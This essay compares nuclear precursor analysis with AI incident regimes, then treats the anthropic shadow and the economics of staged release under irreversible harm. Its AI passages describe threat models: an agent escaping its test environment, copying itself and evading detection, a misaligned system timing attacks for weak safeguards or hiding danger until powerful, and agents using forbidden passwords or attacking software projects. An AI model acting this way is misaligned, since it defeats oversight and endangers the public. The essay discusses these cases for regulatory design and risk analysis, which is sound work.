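The accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American nuclear power plant, had a close precursor 18 months earlier. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply that carried heat away from its reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor that day, and the introduction to his article, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, describes the event as starting almost exactly like the Three Mile Island accident.

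A misleading gauge made the leak hard to recognise. Operators judged how much water the reactor had from the level in a connected tank called the pressurizer. As pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge rose while the reactor was losing water. Operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water.

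This did little harm at Davis-Besse. The President's Commission that investigated the later accident found that the reactor had been at only 9% power and that the crew had blocked the leak after about 20 minutes.

On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The gauge misled the crew in the same way, and they also cut back the emergency pumps. But this reactor had been running at nearly full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactive material reached the public.

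Both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had investigated the 1977 event, but according to the commission, neither told other plants what operators should do if it happened again. Joseph Kelly, an engineer at the company, proposed new instructions in November 1977. Bert Dunn, another engineer there, warned in a February 1978 memo that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Staff in another department asked whether the new instructions could cause a different problem by filling the system with water. Their question was still unresolved when the accident happened more than a year after Dunn's memo.

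Invented numbers can illustrate how much those instructions might have helped. Suppose that after a valve sticks open at full power, there is a 20% chance that the crew misses the leak for two hours, and a 50% chance that a crew that misses it also cuts back the pumps. The chance of core damage is then 10%. If a page of correct instructions reduced those two chances to 5% and 4%, the chance of core damage would fall to 0.2% without any new equipment.

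The NRC had no such analysis programme at the time. An expert review had recommended one in 1978, but the agency set it up only in the summer of 1979, after the accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The programme's first major report came out in 1982.

Another incident at Davis-Besse, in June 1985, tested what the industry had learned. The plant lost its feedwater again, an operator's error disabled the emergency supply, and a relief valve failed to close properly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the incident had about a 1 in 100 chance of damaging the core. This time the operators closed off the valve, restored the emergency supply by hand and used a high-pressure injection pump to bring down the pressure in the reactor's cooling system.

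Nuclear operators learned mostly from the accident itself. The right people already had most of the information they needed from the precursor, but that information reached every control room only after a core had melted. Learning this way is acceptable if an industry's accidents leave the containment, the engineers and the regulator intact.

### What an AI version would need

To do the same for AI, a regulator would first need reports of events that harmed nobody. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that other security-critical industries define incidents by clear criteria and include near misses. For example, a nuclear operator notified the NRC in 2024 because one plant's secondary containment had been inoperable for eight hours. California's SB 53 and the similar state laws mostly require reports only after death, injury or disaster.

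The regulator would also need a model of how an event could lead to catastrophe. Suppose the server agent leaves its test environment and the developer stops it. Analysts might decide that a catastrophe would also have required the agent to copy itself to outside computers, avoid detection for months, and gain control of something society can't do without. If they can only narrow the probability of each step to between 1% and 30%, the probability that the event would have led to catastrophe is between 1 in a million and 27 in 1,000. The NRC would barely count an event at the bottom of that range as a precursor, but it would report one at the top to Congress.

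Multiplying probabilities can also mislead if one ability helps with every step. If three steps each have a 10% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 1 in 1,000. If an agent able to complete one step would complete all three, the chance is 1 in 10. Nuclear analysts face a mild version of this problem when a single maintenance error disables several pumps. The problem would be much worse with a misaligned agent, because it could choose the moment when the safeguards were weakest. Such an agent would resemble an intruder more than a broken pump, and the NRC's programme doesn't analyse security-related events.

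Reactors also change far more slowly than AI models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed ten years of precursors and found no new ways for components to fail. An AI developer may release several versions in ten months, so a carefully estimated probability could be out of date before anyone used it.

Developers can replay an AI incident many times, which is impossible with a reactor accident. They can restore an agent to the moment before the incident, put it in a copy of the environment and measure how often it goes further than it did the first time. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar after Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. As long as the agent doesn't recognise the replay as a test, developers could estimate how often the early steps towards a catastrophe happen, such as an escaped agent trying to copy itself, but not whether society would have recovered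 at the end.

Until better models exist, a regulator could do without probabilities. Under the 2025 proposal, developers would write down why their system poses no unacceptable risk to national security, and any event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident. For instance, if a novice used the system to design and spread malware, that would weaken the claim that the developer had listed all the important risks, even if the document never mentioned malware. This approach identifies which assumption failed, but not how close the failure came to disaster. The proposal leaves open how it would apply to open-weight models.

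Developers can also adopt the search for overlapping faults with little effort. An agent's attempt to use a forbidden password is a minor event on its own, and so is a three-hour gap in monitoring. If both happen on the same night, someone should investigate what the agent did after the attempt.

Collecting warnings won't be enough, because OpenAI's staff saw an alarm weeks before the Hugging Face attack became public and let the test continue. The history of Davis-Besse suggests that the regulator should make a named official responsible for sending each lesson to every developer and checking how they responded.

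### Can survivors trust a clean record?

Failures that leave no survivors raise a further puzzle, because anyone who looks back at history will find that humanity has never gone extinct, however dangerous the past was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name, which dealt mainly with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

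In their simplest model, a disaster had a probability $P$ of happening in the past, and if it did, observers would exist today with probability $Q$. The chance that observers who exist today find the disaster in their history is

$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}$$

If $P$ is 50% and $Q$ is 10%, this comes to about 9%. Observers who estimated the danger directly from the record would underestimate it by a factor of about 5.5. As $Q$ approaches zero, almost every observer sees a record with no catastrophes, whatever the true risk. On this view, the absence of past catastrophes is not evidence that catastrophes nobody survives are unlikely.

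The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects that conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that nobody could observe their own extinction, but denies that this biases what survivors should infer. Their evidence includes their own survival, which was less likely if the danger was great.

Imagine 1,000 planets that all adopt a new technology. On 500 of them it has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and on the other 500 the chance is 10%. About 50 of the more dangerous planets and 450 of the safer ones survive. People on every surviving planet see no catastrophe in their past, as Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom would predict. But 90% of the surviving planets are the safer kind, so people who initially thought the two kinds equally likely should now be 90% confident that they live on a safer planet.

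Thomas's argument is stronger. The formula correctly gives the chance of finding a disaster in a survivor's history, but survivors who want to know the risk should also count their own existence as evidence. They can therefore treat survival like any other failure-free record, and a short record is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose people consider an annual extinction risk of 1% and one of 0.01% equally likely. Surviving for ten years lowers their confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to about 47.5%.

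Precursors avoid most of this difficulty because people usually survive them. If each precursor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, a world that goes through a hundred of them has about a 90% chance of surviving them all. If somebody recorded those events, the survivors could learn much more from them than from the fact that they are alive.

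## How fast should release proceed when harm may be permanent?

A regulator that can't rule out a permanent harm still has to decide whether to release a system now, release it in stages or hold it back. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, when their main examples were forests. In their models, a slow start is better if someone will learn something useful in the meantime, but the possibility of permanent harm isn't enough on its own to justify one.

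### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government could clear a forest for a mine. Nobody can restore the forest once it is cleared, but if the government waits, it can still clear the forest next year. If it will know more by then, waiting has a benefit that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, with the example of a ring road through public forests around Paris.

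Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version of the argument, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a government can clear a forest for a mine now or wait a year, and clearing can't be undone. The mine would earn 3 this year. Next year it would either earn 10 or, if the forest turns out to be precious, lose 8, with equal probability. Clearing now is worth 3 + 1 = 4 on average. Waiting, and clearing only if the forest turns out not to be precious, is worth 5 on average, so it is the better choice even though the mine is expected to make a profit in both years. Dasgupta points out that this holds even if the government is not averse to risk.

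If the mine earned 5 this year, though, clearing now would be worth 6 and the government shouldn't wait. Graham-Tomasi (1985) also notes, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, that the prospect of learning shouldn't affect the first decision if nobody could discover that it was wrong.

### A limited stage before full release

Suppose an AI system would yield benefits worth 10 in each of two periods after full release. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case full release causes one permanent loss of 150. Without discounting, the expected value of releasing it fully now is 10 + 10 − (10% × 150) = 5.

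The regulator could instead begin with a limited stage that yields 2 and does no harm. If the system is dangerous, this stage reveals the danger with probability $q$ and the regulator stops. Otherwise full release follows in the second period. The plan is worth

$$2 + 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1(1-q)(10-150) = 11 - 14(1-q)$$

which is more than 5 only if $q$ exceeds about 57%. Below that, the regulator gives up 8 in the first period and gets too little information in return.

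The quasi-option value is what learning adds to the value of the limited stage. Without learning, the stage is worth only 2, because the regulator wouldn't follow it with a full release that gains 10 and loses 15 on average. If the stage always reveals a danger when there is one, it is worth 11, so the quasi-option value is 9. If it reveals the danger only half the time, it is worth 4 and the quasi-option value is 2, but releasing fully now is still better. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected another economist who had confused the value of learning, which is never negative, with the overall advantage of waiting, which can be.

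If the permanent loss is 300, full release now is worth −10, while never releasing is worth 0. The staged plan is worth $11 - 29(1-q)$, so it beats never releasing if $q$ exceeds about 62%. The regulator can also stop after a clean first stage and keep that stage's benefit of 2, so a harmless limited stage always beats never releasing. Going on to full release is the best choice only if $q$ exceeds about 69%. At 65%, for example, a clean stage leaves a 3.7% chance that the system is dangerous, so full release would bring an average loss of about 11 against a gain of 10.

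The limited stage looks much worse if it can itself cause a permanent loss. Let $h$ be the chance that a dangerous system causes a permanent loss of $L$ before anyone can stop it. Even if the stage reveals every other danger, this risk reduces the plan's value to $11 - 0.1hL$.

| Permanent loss | Value of full release now | Detection needed if the first stage is harmless | Highest tolerable $h$ if detection is otherwise perfect |
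|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5 | 57% | 40% |
| 300 | −10 | 69% | 37% |
| 3,000 | −280 | 97% | 3.7% |
| 30,000 | −2,980 | 99.7% | 0.37% |

When the possible loss is very large, the first stage has to be almost perfect at both revealing and containing danger. If a misaligned system behaved well until it had enough power, $q$ would be close to zero, however long the stage lasted.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's slow start

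Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In their example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. When it arrives, half the sectors using the new technology can't switch back. The damage in each sector grows with the technology's capabilities.

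Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If $\mu$ is the current probability that it is, and $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which such a disaster arrives, then

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds its expected permanent loss. In the example, that happens when

$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(\delta-1)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

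The left side is the extra output from using the new technology ($Q_N$) instead of the old one ($Q_O$). On the right, $\mu\lambda$ is the current yearly chance of disaster and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket adds up the old output the sector would permanently lose and the damage it would suffer in excess of the new technology's output. Here $\delta$ is damage as a multiple of that output, $\rho$ is the discount rate, and the two $g$ terms are the technologies' growth rates.

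The table applies this rule to Acemoglu and Lensman's example, in which damage ranges from one to five times output and the old technology grows by 2% a year.

| Years without disaster | Remaining chance of disaster | Sectors switched if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Sectors switched if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
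| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

Adoption starts slowly because the first sectors to switch take the risk when society knows least about it, and speeds up once disaster seems unlikely. A faster-growing technology takes longer to spread through the whole economy because its potential damage also grows faster, and because so much of its value lies in the distant future that a short delay loses relatively little of it.

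The dates are only illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions. Damage of one to five times a sector's output is far less severe than extinction. They treat damage as interchangeable with lost consumption, and acknowledge an objection that this may not hold for existential risk.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax could slow them down, but a single rate for all sectors can't stop the most harmful uses from coming first if those uses are also profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors may use the technology freely and the others must wait until it has a longer record. Under this approach, an AI system could draft advertisements long before it was allowed to run a power grid.

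### Gans's reply

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about harms at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They call this a simplification, but think it reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and also models the case where people learn about harms only through use.

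In Gans's model, the chance of exposing a harm in the first of two periods equals the share of possible use that the regulator allows. Suppose full use produces a benefit of 10 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 40 per period. If the regulator could learn nothing from use, it should allow use only if the chance of harm is below 25%. The table gives the best level of first-period use when use can expose harm, with no discount for the future.

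| Chance that the technology is harmful | No learning | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full use | Full use | Two-thirds |
| 28% | None | Full use | 43% |
| 35% | None | Full use | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

If the chance of harm is 35%, a regulator who can reverse the decision should allow full use, even though the first period loses 4 on average. By the second period the regulator will know whether the technology is harmful, and the 65% chance that it is harmless makes that period worth 6.5 on average. If adoption is irreversible, optimists should slow down and moderate pessimists should allow some use to learn more.

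Fisher and Hanemann described the same disagreement in 1985. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought the second case was often more relevant to environmental decisions. They added that even when only development can provide the information, the amount of development required matters.

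Staged release works best when limited use reveals much about a system's harms. For example, a study of tens of thousands of tasks could expose a common fault in the server agent before it performed a billion. Small stages are less useful in Gans's model, where a release to 1% of users has only a 1% chance of exposing a harm. That is too pessimistic for data loss or outages, but may be about right for harms that appear only at scale. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as hard to assess without real use.

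Gans is mainly concerned with familiar harms, not with a system escaping human control. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style article, he prefers small experiments over a pause while people can still limit the damage. His reasoning supports releasing an agent fairly quickly if users can undo its mistakes. It gives little support to publishing a dangerous model's weights to see what happens, since the developer could first learn a good deal by hosting the model on its own servers.

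### Later models

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, the firm may know more than the regulator and cares too little about harm to others. They find that the safest policy, judged by its worst case, is to limit how far the firm can scale up in each period and revise the limit as evidence arrives. The firm is free to go more slowly. Such caution is welcome, because a firm that holds back despite having so much to gain may know something the regulator doesn't.

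This fits staged release well, since each stage sets a maximum that the developer doesn't have to reach. But the regulator still has to estimate the danger to choose that maximum, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set and enforce it.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) finds that a company may do best to run a pilot early and delay full deployment, if it learns enough from the pilot. The risk in that model is being stuck with obsolete technology, so the result is poor evidence about catastrophe.

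Waiting can also give researchers time to reduce the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that puts all its computing power into safety research for a while, then resumes its original development path. The scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is much less productive, no plan can both keep the monthly risk below the proposed ceiling and finish on time.

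Gan also separates the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of keeping an existing one in use. A pause stops only the first. A regulator that holds a release at its current stage may therefore still be taking a risk every month, unlike the regulator in the two-period example, whose first stage was harmless.

### Rivals and the cost of delay

The two-period example has no competitors. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous systems. The first to release earns 10, the second earns 2, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 50 whoever caused it. If both will release eventually and the order doesn't affect the risk, each earns 8 more by going first, whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 50%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives the more general result that a catastrophe cost shared equally by all rivals has no effect on when they choose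 to deploy.

A regulator with authority over both developers could make them wait. If one is abroad, delay may let it take the lead. Gan therefore treats a rival's expected catch-up time, about a year in the scenario, as a deadline, which would make a long first stage impractical even if that stage were informative.

Delay also harms the public. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a developer that gives selected defenders early access before publishing a model's weights, and it counts a fixed loss for each year of delay. If defenders take six months on average to put protections in place, and finish at random times, 39% will have finished after three months, 63% after six and 86% after twelve. Fewer defenders finish in each extra month, but the public loses as much as in the month before.

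Delay can also cause permanent losses. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes this point about climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. With AI, a patient may die before a delayed system helps find a treatment. If the limited stage in the two-period example caused a permanent loss of 4 in this way, it would have to reveal danger about 86% of the time, instead of 57%, to be better than a full release with a possible loss of 150.
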